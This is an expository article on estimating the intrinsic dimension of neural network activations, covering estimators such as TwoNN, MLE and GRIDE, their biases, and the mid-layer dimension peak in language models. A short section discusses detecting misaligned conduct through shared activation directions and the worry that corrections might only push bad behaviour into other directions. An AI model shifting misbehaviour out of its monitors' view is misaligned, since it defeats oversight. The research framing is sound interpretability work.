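# The intrinsic dimension of neural network representations, and whether different failures share a few directions

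## Activations, directions and the meanings of dimension

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes its output from them. The intrinsic dimension of a layer's representation is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set that the data occupy. For layers with thousands of numbers per input, common estimates are only a few dozen. Researchers use intrinsic dimension to compare layers and models. In related work, they study whether the failures of language models, from false statements to malicious advice, can also be explained by a few directions in the space these numbers define.

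### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). The length of the list is the ambient dimension, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Each activation is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. Ten thousand tokens give a cloud of ten thousand points, whose shape one can study.

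Most current language models are transformers, and most of the activations in this literature come from one place inside them, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a running sum. The model first converts a token into a vector, the embedding x₀. Each layer then has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms the vector of each token separately. A block takes the current vector as its input and adds its output back in. If a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, the stream after two layers holds

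x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

and so on up to the last layer. No block overwrites the vector. What an early block adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds its negative.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and all the blocks share them. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are therefore about 100 neurons per stream dimension in the earlier layers and another 100 in the later ones. Each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention block, works with a small part of the space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can write to parts that do not overlap.

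One could rotate the whole activation space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no strong reason to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to mean anything by itself, and researchers look at directions instead. A direction is a unit vector v, a list of 4,096 numbers whose length as an arrow is one. The product v·x measures how far an activation x extends along v. Steering replaces x with x + αv while the model runs, to see what behaviour changes. Ablation replaces x with x − (v·x)v, which removes the component of x along v, to see what behaviour depended on it. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations for one group of cases, such as false statements, and subtract the average for another, such as true ones. The result is called a mean-difference direction.

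A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by combining given directions. One direction spans a line, and two different directions span a plane. *Talking Heads* describes features that early layers write into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read. One of these subspaces, in the early OpenAI model GPT-2, has three dimensions.

### A circle in three dimensions

The points (cos θ, sin θ, 5), with the angle θ going from 0 to 360 degrees, form a circle in ordinary space. Each point is a list of three numbers, so the ambient dimension is three. The third number never changes, so all the variation lies in the first two directions. Both are needed, because each carries half the variance. The circle's intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, θ, locates any point on it.

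The circle is a simple example of a manifold, a set that looks flat up close. A short arc of it is nearly a straight segment. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move while staying on the set. The number of linear directions is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the set, and it is always at least as large as the intrinsic dimension. Real data varies at least a little in every direction, so researchers replace the exact linear count with a summary of how the variance is spread across directions, such as the effective rank.

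The number of directions that change a network's behaviour is separate from both of these counts, and one has to intervene on the network to find it. Suppose the next layer's output depends only on the first coordinate. Moving a point along the second coordinate then does not change the output, although that direction carries half the variance. Or suppose the layer switches its output whenever the third coordinate rises above 6. That coordinate is 5 for every point in the data, so it has no variance, but moving it to 7 flips the output.

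### The same counts in photographs and weekdays

In real data the gap between the first two counts can be much wider. *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2022) analyses greyscale photographs of a car, taken every five degrees around it. Each photograph has 384 by 288 pixels, so it is a point with 110,592 coordinates. Only the camera angle differs between photographs, so one coordinate should be enough to describe them. The points do fall on a loop, but the loop bends and twists. The paper uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, then the next greatest at right angles to it, and so on. The first 20 directions together accounted for 91.5% of the variance.

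Language models also contain loops. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do the months. Many earlier papers had assumed that a model represents each concept along a single line. The weekday circle is still "linear" in the sense that it fits into a small flat subspace, but it needs more than one direction. Engels and colleagues count a two-dimensional feature as really two-dimensional if no rotation or shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail that test because they are two separate facts about a place. The weekday circle comes much closer to passing it than typical clusters of features do. By intervening on the circle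 in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues showed that these models use it to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday.

Points on the ring between two days, such as Tuesday and Wednesday, may not represent the time between them, such as Tuesday night. Engels and colleagues reported some evidence that they do, with early hours shifting the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, using short sentences that pair 22 clock times with each of the seven days. The first principal direction of the weekday activations mostly tracked clock time, while the second and third held the ring. Of the variation between hours, 99.8% lay outside the plane of the ring. Clock time moved activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with the 44 to 60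 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases with no time in them, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the ring affects predictions. They gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and recorded which hour it predicted. Although the ring is the most striking shape in these activations, steering the weekday activation along it, towards the next or the previous day, barely changed the hour. They then took the difference between "late" and "early" activations, kept only the part that lies off the ring, and steered equally strongly along that. This moved the prediction by one to two hours. The ring does matter for weekday arithmetic, so any count of the directions that change behaviour depends on which behaviour one tests.

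The same experiments make it unclear whether the ring has intrinsic dimension one. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early layer's activation around the ring at constant speed, the model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed fast in between. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations gathered around the seven days and did not fill the arcs between them. A closed curve has dimension one, whereas seven isolated points have dimension zero. The analysts had fitted the curve through seven averages.

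### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Without limits on the manifold, this has little content, since a long enough winding curve can pass close to any finite set of points. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) therefore caps the manifold's volume and sets a minimum for its reach, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. Sharp bends and parts that nearly touch make the reach small. The test checks whether some manifold of dimension d within those limits has a small mean squared distance to the data. The number of samples it needs depends on d, the volume, the reach and the desired accuracy, but not on the ambient dimension. The paper also notes that PCA works well when data lie near a flat subspace and badly when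 they lie near a curved manifold. This is one reason researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbouring points.

The hypothesis has a physical motivation for images, since a few factors such as camera position and lighting cause most of the variation between pictures, but text has no equally obvious one. Whiteley and colleagues propose a statistical explanation that would cover both. They suppose that every data point has a hidden location, such as a camera angle or a topic, in some simple space, and that each of the point's many numbers is a different random function of that location plus noise. With enough points, and enough numbers for each, the leading principal components concentrate around a manifold. Under further conditions, that manifold has the same topology as the hidden space, so a circle of camera positions produces a closed loop.

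The hypothesis is of interest partly because it could explain why deep networks work well. *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (Partovi Nia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a widespread belief that they work well because their data have few intrinsic dimensions. It cites a proof that, under some conditions, how well a network can approximate a function depends strongly on the intrinsic dimension and only weakly on the ambient one.

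It is less clear how far the hypothesis is true. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2026), in *Statistical Exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis*, call it "a widely accepted tenet" of machine learning, while Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, call its validity debated. Much of the doubt is about whether a single smooth manifold can describe all the data. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that images of different classes of object lie on disconnected pieces, and that estimates of dimension differ between classes. For language models, *Manifold Bandits* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which token embeddings had singular points and a local dimension that varied from place to place, which a single smooth manifold does not permit. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accordingly assumes a manifold only within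 small neighbourhoods of similar meaning. This weaker version seems safer, but it implies that a single intrinsic dimension for a whole layer may average over pieces that differ a good deal.

### Intrinsic dimension as a number of parameters

"Intrinsic dimension" also refers to the number of trainable parameters a task requires. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted a network's weights to a random subspace of d dimensions during training, and raised d until the network reached 90% of its normal performance. A network with 199,210 parameters for recognising handwritten digits needed about 750 dimensions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, needed only about 200 to tune the language model RoBERTa-Large to the same standard on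 a paraphrase test. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, still use the term this way, comparing styles of written reasoning by how many parameters must be trained for a model to learn from them. In a related result, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems by training 13 parameters. These numbers, which take repeated training runs to find, describe the weights and do not give the dimension of the activations. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) also draws this distinction.

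### The claim about failures

The claim about failures, which has stronger and weaker versions, is that false statements, wrong answers, misaligned conduct and other failures of language models correspond to a small number of shared directions in activation space. If this were true, a few monitors or corrections along those directions could detect or prevent many kinds of failure, perhaps including kinds that nobody had thought to test for.

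David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, an AI alignment group, express a broader form of this hope in *Thousand-dimensional structure* (2026). They hope that roughly a thousand dimensions describe how different aspects of a model's behaviour go together, and they reject the idea of a single dimension from good to evil. A thousand dimensions would still be far easier to study than a trillion parameters. But Africa and Irving worry that developers who correct a model along those dimensions might only push the bad behaviour into another thousand.

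## How dimension is estimated from distances between points

To estimate a layer's intrinsic dimension, researchers collect its activations for many inputs and measure the distances between them. If the points are spread evenly, the number within radius r of any one of them grows like r^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line. On a flat sheet it quadruples the circle's area and therefore the count, and in a solid block the factor is eight. The dimension of the surrounding space makes no difference. A curled sheet in a space of 4,096 dimensions still gives a factor of four, as long as the radius is small compared with the curl.

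Pointwise dimension turns this into a definition. Let P(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point falls within distance r of a point x. The pointwise dimension at x is

d(x) = the limit of ln P(r) / ln r as r shrinks to zero.

If P(r) = c·r^d, the fraction equals d + ln c / ln r, where the constant c reflects how densely the data sit around x. As r shrinks, ln r goes to minus infinity, so the second term vanishes and only the exponent d remains. Schulte and Rügamer show that the usual estimators for neural networks, TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE, all target this quantity.

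The limit as the radius shrinks to zero can't be computed from a finite sample, because no points lie closer than the nearest neighbour. One older approach counts the points within several radii and estimates the dimension from how fast the count grows, but the number of points it needs rises exponentially with the dimension. TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE instead use ratios of distances to near neighbours.

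### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is at least one.

Suppose the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour, and take r₂ as fixed. The ball of radius r₂ then has exactly one other point inside it, the nearest neighbour, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The ratio μ exceeds some number x exactly when this neighbour lies within r₂/x of the centre. A ball of radius r₂/x has (1/x)^d times the volume of the full ball, so

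P(μ > x) = x^(−d).

The formula does not include the density, because both distances shrink by the same factor in a crowded region and their ratio stays the same. For the same reason, multiplying every activation by a constant leaves the estimate unchanged.

Taking logarithms gives P(ln μ > t) = e^(−dt). This is an exponential distribution, and its mean is 1/d. One can therefore average ln μ over all N points and take the reciprocal:

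estimated d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N).

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. Their logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077, which add up to 0.423, so the estimated dimension is 5 / 0.423, or about 11.8. Replacing N with N − 1 removes a slight upward bias and gives 9.5, but makes no practical difference with thousands of points. Five points are far too few for a useful estimate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.8 to 24 even if the density is constant. With 10,000 points, the random error falls to about 1%.

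In this example, the ratio 1.20 supplies 43% of the sum. Very large ratios often come from stray points in sparse regions, where the density is not constant, so Facco and colleagues limit their effect by fitting a line. Since −ln P(μ > x) = d·ln x, a plot of the left side, estimated from the sorted ratios, against ln x should be a straight line through the origin with slope d. They fit this line without the largest 10% of the ratios. For 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, the slope was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. For a 14-dimensional cube, it changed only from 14.09 to 13.91, and for a rolled-up sheet it was 2.01 both times.

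### MLE and GRIDE

The maximum likelihood estimator, or MLE, is older and uses more neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, look for the value of d that makes the observed distances most probable. Let T_i(x) be the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour. If the density is constant out to the k-th neighbour, the k − 1 nearer ones are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches it. By the argument used for TwoNN, the values of ln(T_k/T_i) then average 1/d, and the estimate at x is

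estimated d(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ ln( T_k(x) / T_i(x) ) ]^(−1), with i running from 1 to k − 1.

For k = 2 the sum has a single term, the ln μ of TwoNN.

Estimating the dimension of the whole dataset requires combining the estimates from individual points. Levina and Bickel averaged them. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out in 2005 that one should average their reciprocals and invert the result, and researchers now usually do so. The choice matters most when k is small. In the example with five ratios, averaging the estimates gives 20.0 instead of 11.8, because the point with ratio 1.02 has an estimate of 50.

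Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, returned to using two distances per point but measured them to more distant neighbours. Their estimator, GRIDE, usually compares the distances to neighbours k/2 and k, for instance the 32nd and the 64th. The ball that reaches the 64th neighbour holds about twice as many points as the one that reaches the 32nd, so it should have about twice the volume and, in d dimensions, a radius 2^(1/d) times as large. If the 64th neighbour is typically 7% farther away than the 32nd, d is roughly ln 2 / ln 1.07, or about 10.

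For an exact estimate one needs the full distribution of the ratio. With n = k/2, its density is

f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(n−1) / [ B(n, n) · μ^((2n−1)d + 1) ],

where B is the beta function, which here only makes the total probability equal one. For n = 1 this reduces to d·μ^(−d−1), the density for TwoNN. No formula gives the best d directly when n is larger, but the likelihood has a single peak, which a computer finds easily. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis that also derives GRIDE, plots these distributions for dimensions 1, 2, 5 and 10. They overlap less and less as k grows, so each ratio says more about the dimension.

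Using farther neighbours requires the density to be roughly constant over a larger region. The derivation of MLE also requires the distance ratios to be independent, but at large k they are not, because MLE uses every distance up to the k-th neighbour and nearby points share many neighbours. Denti and colleagues argue that GRIDE is less affected because it uses only two distances per point.

### Noise and the choice of scale

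Noise raises the estimated dimension at short distances. If points are scattered slightly above and below a flat sheet, they look two-dimensional at distances much larger than the scatter, but at least three-dimensional at distances smaller than it. Facco and colleagues give the example of a large molecule in motion. A molecule with N atoms has 3N coordinates, and all of them vary. But most combinations of movements are nearly impossible because atoms would collide, and a chemist wants to know how many directions allow substantial movement. A network computes its activations without measurement error, but small differences between prompts, spread over many directions, could raise the estimate in the same way.

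Denti and colleagues tested this by adding noise to 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space. The spiral is a curve, so its intrinsic dimension is one.

| Neighbours compared | Estimated dimension | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd (TwoNN) | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| 2nd and 4th | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| 100th and 200th | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| 250th and 500th | 1.56 | 1.557 to 1.562 |
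| 750th and 1,500th | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

The intervals are narrow even where the estimate is three times too high, because they account for the randomness of the sample but not for a badly chosen scale. GRIDE gave the right answer only when it used distances out to the 1,500th neighbour, a neighbourhood containing almost a third of the data. An analyst who did not already know the answer would have little reason to trust that row over the others. In another experiment by Denti and colleagues, with noiseless cubes of two to ten dimensions, the estimates also fell towards one as the neighbourhoods approached the size of the whole dataset, so a low estimate at a very large scale is weak evidence of a simple shape.

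The usual remedy is to try many scales and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate stays constant. Facco and colleagues did this with TwoNN by discarding points at random, which increases the distances between those that remain. For 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, they found a plateau at 13.4 when they kept 300 to 500 images. The full set gave a higher estimate, which they attributed to noise. For photographs of a face that varied in pose and lighting, the plateau was at 3.5, close to the accepted value of three. With GRIDE, one can raise k instead of discarding data. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses such a plateau to choose k for each model.

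Some datasets have no plateau. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, found none in two collections of handwritten digits. They warn that large neighbourhoods can also raise the estimate, because a larger piece of a curved sheet extends into more directions. Their method expands a separate neighbourhood around each point until a statistical test detects a change in density. The test uses the dimension to calculate volumes, so the method starts from the TwoNN estimate and then alternates between updating the neighbourhoods and the dimension. About five rounds are often enough.

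On the larger collection, 70,000 images, this lowered the estimate from 15.19 to 13.47, and on the smaller one from 10.43 to 8.05. Nobody knows the true dimension of either set. The method gave 2.35 on an artificial two-dimensional surface with noise in 20 dimensions.

### Which activations, and how many

A language model has a separate activation for each token, so analysts must choose which tokens to include. Many studies use one point per prompt, the activation of the last token. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. Schulte and Rügamer used the last tokens of 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They ran GRIDE at six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th, and plotted the estimate at each scale and the average.

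Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, also used 10,000 passages, each cut off at a chosen word in its fourth sentence. They reported a separate estimate for each of six scales, with k from 16 to 512, and found that the estimate depends heavily on how many different final words the sample contains.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead recorded one activation for every token a model generated while solving problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They applied MLE to the pooled activations. Successive tokens of an answer share almost all of their context, so a point's nearest neighbours may well come from the same answer. When each passage contributes only one point, the neighbours have to come from other passages. Dimension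 estimates from the two designs therefore describe different sets of points, even for the same layer of the same model, and are not directly comparable.

The number of points can also raise or lower the estimate. More points bring neighbours closer together, which makes the assumption of constant density more accurate but also makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. When Facco and colleagues analysed 9,512 configurations of a small RNA molecule, the estimate was still rising slowly at the full sample size. It also depended on how they measured distance, with two standard measures giving about 9.5 and 8.5. Estimates are easiest to compare when they use the same number of points, distance measure and k.

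### Why high dimensions are hard to measure

Since ln μ averages 1/d, the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only about 0.1% farther in 1,000 dimensions. A computer can measure such small differences, and with 10,000 points the random error is about 1% of the estimate in any dimension. But the same systematic error in ln μ changes the estimate much more when the dimension is high. Suppose uneven density adds 0.001 to the average of ln μ. In 20 dimensions the average rises from 0.050 to 0.051, and the estimate drops from 20 to 19.6. In 1,000 dimensions the average doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, and the estimate drops from 1,000 to 500.

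Errors of this kind are hard to avoid, because in high dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away. If N points are spread evenly in a ball of radius one, the distance from the centre to the nearest point is typically about N^(−1/d), where d is the dimension. With 5,000 points, this distance is 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.65 in 20 dimensions and 0.99 in 1,000. Reducing it to 0.1 in 20 dimensions would take about 10^20 points. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) also note in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

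A neighbourhood this large usually extends past the edge of the data. As the radius grows, a larger share of the neighbourhood lies past the edge, where there are no points, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than r^d and the estimate comes out too low. The 14-dimensional cube whose dimension TwoNN estimated accurately had no edges, because Facco and colleagues joined its opposite faces when calculating distances.

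Schulte and Rügamer measured the error on synthetic data. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from a ball of known dimension, repeated this 20 times for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and MLE with k = 20. Both estimators underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension rose. Changing k did not remove the error. They then fixed the true dimension at 50 and placed the ball in larger and larger ambient spaces. The estimates were still too low but hardly changed, so the error comes from the high intrinsic dimension, not the length of the activations. Earlier tests had mostly used low dimensions, where the error is small.

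Because of this bias, researchers often call their estimates lower bounds, which is reasonable for clean data. But noise can raise an estimate, as when TwoNN gave 2.99 for a noisy curve whose true dimension was one. Sparse sampling could therefore make an estimate of 20 for a layer of 4,096 numbers too low, while small variations in many other directions could raise it above the number of coordinates that matter. The results for evenly filled balls do not provide a correction, since the error depends on the shape and density of the data, which are unknown for activations.

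Other estimators are designed for sparse samples. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) describes one, MiND_KL, that draws as many random points as there are in the data from a ball of each candidate dimension, then picks the dimension whose neighbour distances best match the data. The random points are then subject to the same bias from sparse sampling, but the method works best if the data resemble a ball. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, judged all existing estimators unreliable when neighbourhoods contain too few points, and proposed one based on the flat space that touches the manifold at each point.

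Studies of neural networks have mostly kept using the estimators TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE. If the bias of these estimators were similar in every layer, they could still show which layers have a higher dimension than others. Schulte and Rügamer dispute even this, arguing that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next.

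## How estimated dimension changes from layer to layer

Most published estimates of dimension rise across some layers, which is puzzling if the true dimension cannot rise. In image classifiers, and in language models processing ordinary text, the estimate rises through the early layers, peaks and then falls towards the output. Researchers have linked the position and height of the peak, and the estimate in the last layer, to how well a network performs.

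### Image classifiers

The earliest estimates covered only a network's final representation. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, studied two face-recognition networks and a general image classifier. They linked each image to its nearest neighbours, measured distances along the links, and looked for the dimension of the sphere with the most similar distribution of distances. They estimated a dimension of 12 for FaceNet, which describes a face with 128 numbers, and 16 for SphereFace and 19 for the classifier ResNet-34, which both use 512 numbers.

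To test these estimates, Gong and colleagues trained another network to compress each representation to the estimated number of coordinates while preserving distances. On 100 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was 77.0% with 19 coordinates and 83.4% with all 512. SphereFace recognised 59.75% of matching face pairs with 16 coordinates and 71.26% with its full representation, when both wrongly accepted 0.1% of non-matching pairs. Either some useful information lies outside these coordinates, or the compressing network was imperfect.

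Images have low estimated dimension even before a network processes them. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied MLE directly to pixels, with k from 3 to 20. They got estimates of 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 13 to 26 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images each have 150,528 pixel values. They checked the method on pictures of dogs made by a generator that takes 128 numbers as input. When they varied ten of these numbers and held the rest at zero, the estimate settled near ten.

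They also used the same generator to set the dimension of the data, making pictures of two dog breeds from 16, 32, 64 or 128 freely varying numbers. Classifiers trained to tell the breeds apart needed more training examples to reach a given test error when the pictures were made from more numbers. Enlarging the pictures made little difference. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns the data a network learns from, not the network's layers.

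In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN through the layers of 14 ImageNet classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families. They estimated the dimension separately for seven categories, using 500 images from each, and averaged the results. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about 20% to 40% of the way through, then fell steadily. In the last hidden layer, with about 2,000 images from all categories, it ranged from 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for AlexNet. Ansuini and colleagues treat values above about 20 as lower bounds, so the true peaks could be much higher than 120.

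Networks with a lower estimated dimension in the last hidden layer tended to make fewer errors on new images. Across the 14 networks, the correlation between this dimension and top-5 error (how often the right label is missing from a network's five best guesses) was 0.94. Among the five ResNets, it was 0.99.

Two controls suggest that the shape of the profile comes from learning. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, the profile was nearly flat, so training had raised the dimension of the middle layers and lowered that of the last. Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST with randomly shuffled labels. The network memorised every label but learned nothing that would help it classify new images. Its estimated dimension rose in the second half of the network, almost to the maximum allowed by the size of the output layer, whereas it fell when the labels were correct.

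PCA did not show these differences. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, covering 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components, while the TwoNN estimate of dimension was about 18. The PCA profile also looked much the same before and after training.

Irrelevant variation in the input, such as brightness, may cause the early rise. Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same for all its pixels. The estimated dimension of the images dropped from about 13 to 3, and a network trained on them showed an early rise that was absent with the original images. They attribute the rise to the first layers removing the brightness variation, which stretches the data along one line and is irrelevant to the label. But adding an independent source of variation cannot lower the true dimension. The estimate fell because brightness dominated the distances between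 images. Some of the early rise in larger networks could also occur because the first layers remove a dominant source of variation, which would raise the estimate without raising the true dimension.

### The middle peak in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues studied five language models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024): OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each has 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They drew 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and split them into batches of 10,000. They then applied GRIDE to the last token's activation at every layer, choosing k where the estimate plateaus.

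The estimates were on the order of ten. In four of the models, a peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the output. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, the estimate stayed low in every layer. Across Pythia checkpoints, the peak grew as training went on. As with the image classifiers, the profile depends on what the network has learned.

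Several other changes happen at about the same depth. Passages that are nearest neighbours at the peak tend to be far apart in the first layer, so the model has regrouped them by then. Cheng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on each layer's activations. Around the peak, these became worse at recovering a sentence's length and words, but reached or approached their best accuracy at detecting faulty syntax, incoherent meaning and events in an implausible order. The accuracy of linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off within the peak, although the dimension estimates came from other collections of text.

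The peak layers of different models resemble each other too. If two passages are close neighbours in the peak layers of one model, they tend to be close in those of another. Neighbours in OPT and Pythia, which had the highest peaks, predicted neighbours in the other models better than the reverse. Some layers outside the peaks also matched, so two layers can be similar without having a high dimension.

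Models whose peak started earlier were better at predicting text. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and average surprisal, a measure of prediction error, was 0.65 (p = 0.01). Higher peaks tended to go with lower surprisal, but the correlation of −0.46 could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Because the 15 points come from only five models, they are not independent, and both p-values are probably too small.

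The peak's role is less clear. In earlier work on transformers for images and proteins, Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues found the most meaningful representations in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. Cheng and colleagues think method may explain part of the disagreement, since Valeriani's group averaged the activations of all tokens instead of taking the last one, and used a different kind of classifier to look for meaning.

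### Sentence structure and vocabulary

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) again found the peak in the middle layers, using TwoNN and 100-word passages in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*). To test which features of a sentence raise the estimate, they then compared sets of sentences that differ in one respect.

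One comparison used two sets of sentences, all with four short clauses. The simpler set joined the clauses with "and", while the other used "that" to nest each clause inside the one before, as in "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". The two sets had nearly the same dimension in the early layers. They separated at or shortly before the peak in five of the six models, and earlier in Qwen. After that, the nested sentences had the higher dimension. The gap was smaller with three clauses and slight or absent with two.

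Other kinds of difficulty affected the estimates differently. People find "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" harder to read than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder sentences had a higher dimension before the peak, but after the peak the difference disappeared, and in four models it reversed. Sentences in which a clause could describe either of two people had slightly higher estimates across most layers. Longer inputs also generally had higher estimates, so comparing the levels of two profiles tells us little unless their inputs have similar lengths.

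Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing a layer within the peak changed the prediction particularly often for the nested sentences. In Qwen, the sensitive layers came just after the peak, and in Gemma, removing a layer late in the peak affected the simpler sentences more. In the other two comparisons, the peak layers were not especially important. The results support the idea that these layers process nested structure, but they do not isolate the role of dimension, because removing a layer removes everything it does.

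These comparisons use closely matched sentences, which matters because vocabulary alone can change the result. Osman and colleagues found that in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, passages ending in a noun had a higher dimension than passages ending in a preposition. But their sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, the passages ending in a preposition had the higher dimension.

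The reversal happens because activations for the same final word cluster together. If a word has more than k passages, all k neighbours of an activation can come from the same word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. With fewer passages per word, some neighbours must come from other words. The clusters loosen in later layers, so for some combinations of k and vocabulary the estimate starts low and climbs towards the output, partly because more of the neighbours come from other words. A different choice of passages can change the shape of a profile as well as its height.

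### Model width and multiple-choice questions

The estimates hardly depend on the length of the activations. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) measured six smaller models on Wikipedia passages, using about 1,800 activations per layer from every token position.

| Model | Numbers per activation | TwoNN, peak | MLE, peak | MLE, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
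| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks are 1% to 3% of the ambient dimension. They stay between 19 and 22 across models, even though the ambient dimension nearly triples. Representing the same text could take about the same number of coordinates in every model. The similarity could also come partly from TwoNN's downward bias, since all the samples were small.

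Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied the most models, 28, with widths from 768 to 4,096. They used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, grammar, sentiment, and cause and effect, and applied MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE to the last token of each prompt. Most estimates were between 5 and 37.

They estimated the dimension at two places in each layer. It clearly rose and then fell in the output of the MLP block, but changed more smoothly in the residual stream, often in one direction. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in the residual stream, so the peak there seems to be less pronounced for multiple-choice prompts than for ordinary text. This may be because multiple-choice prompts follow a template and probably end in much the same way each time.

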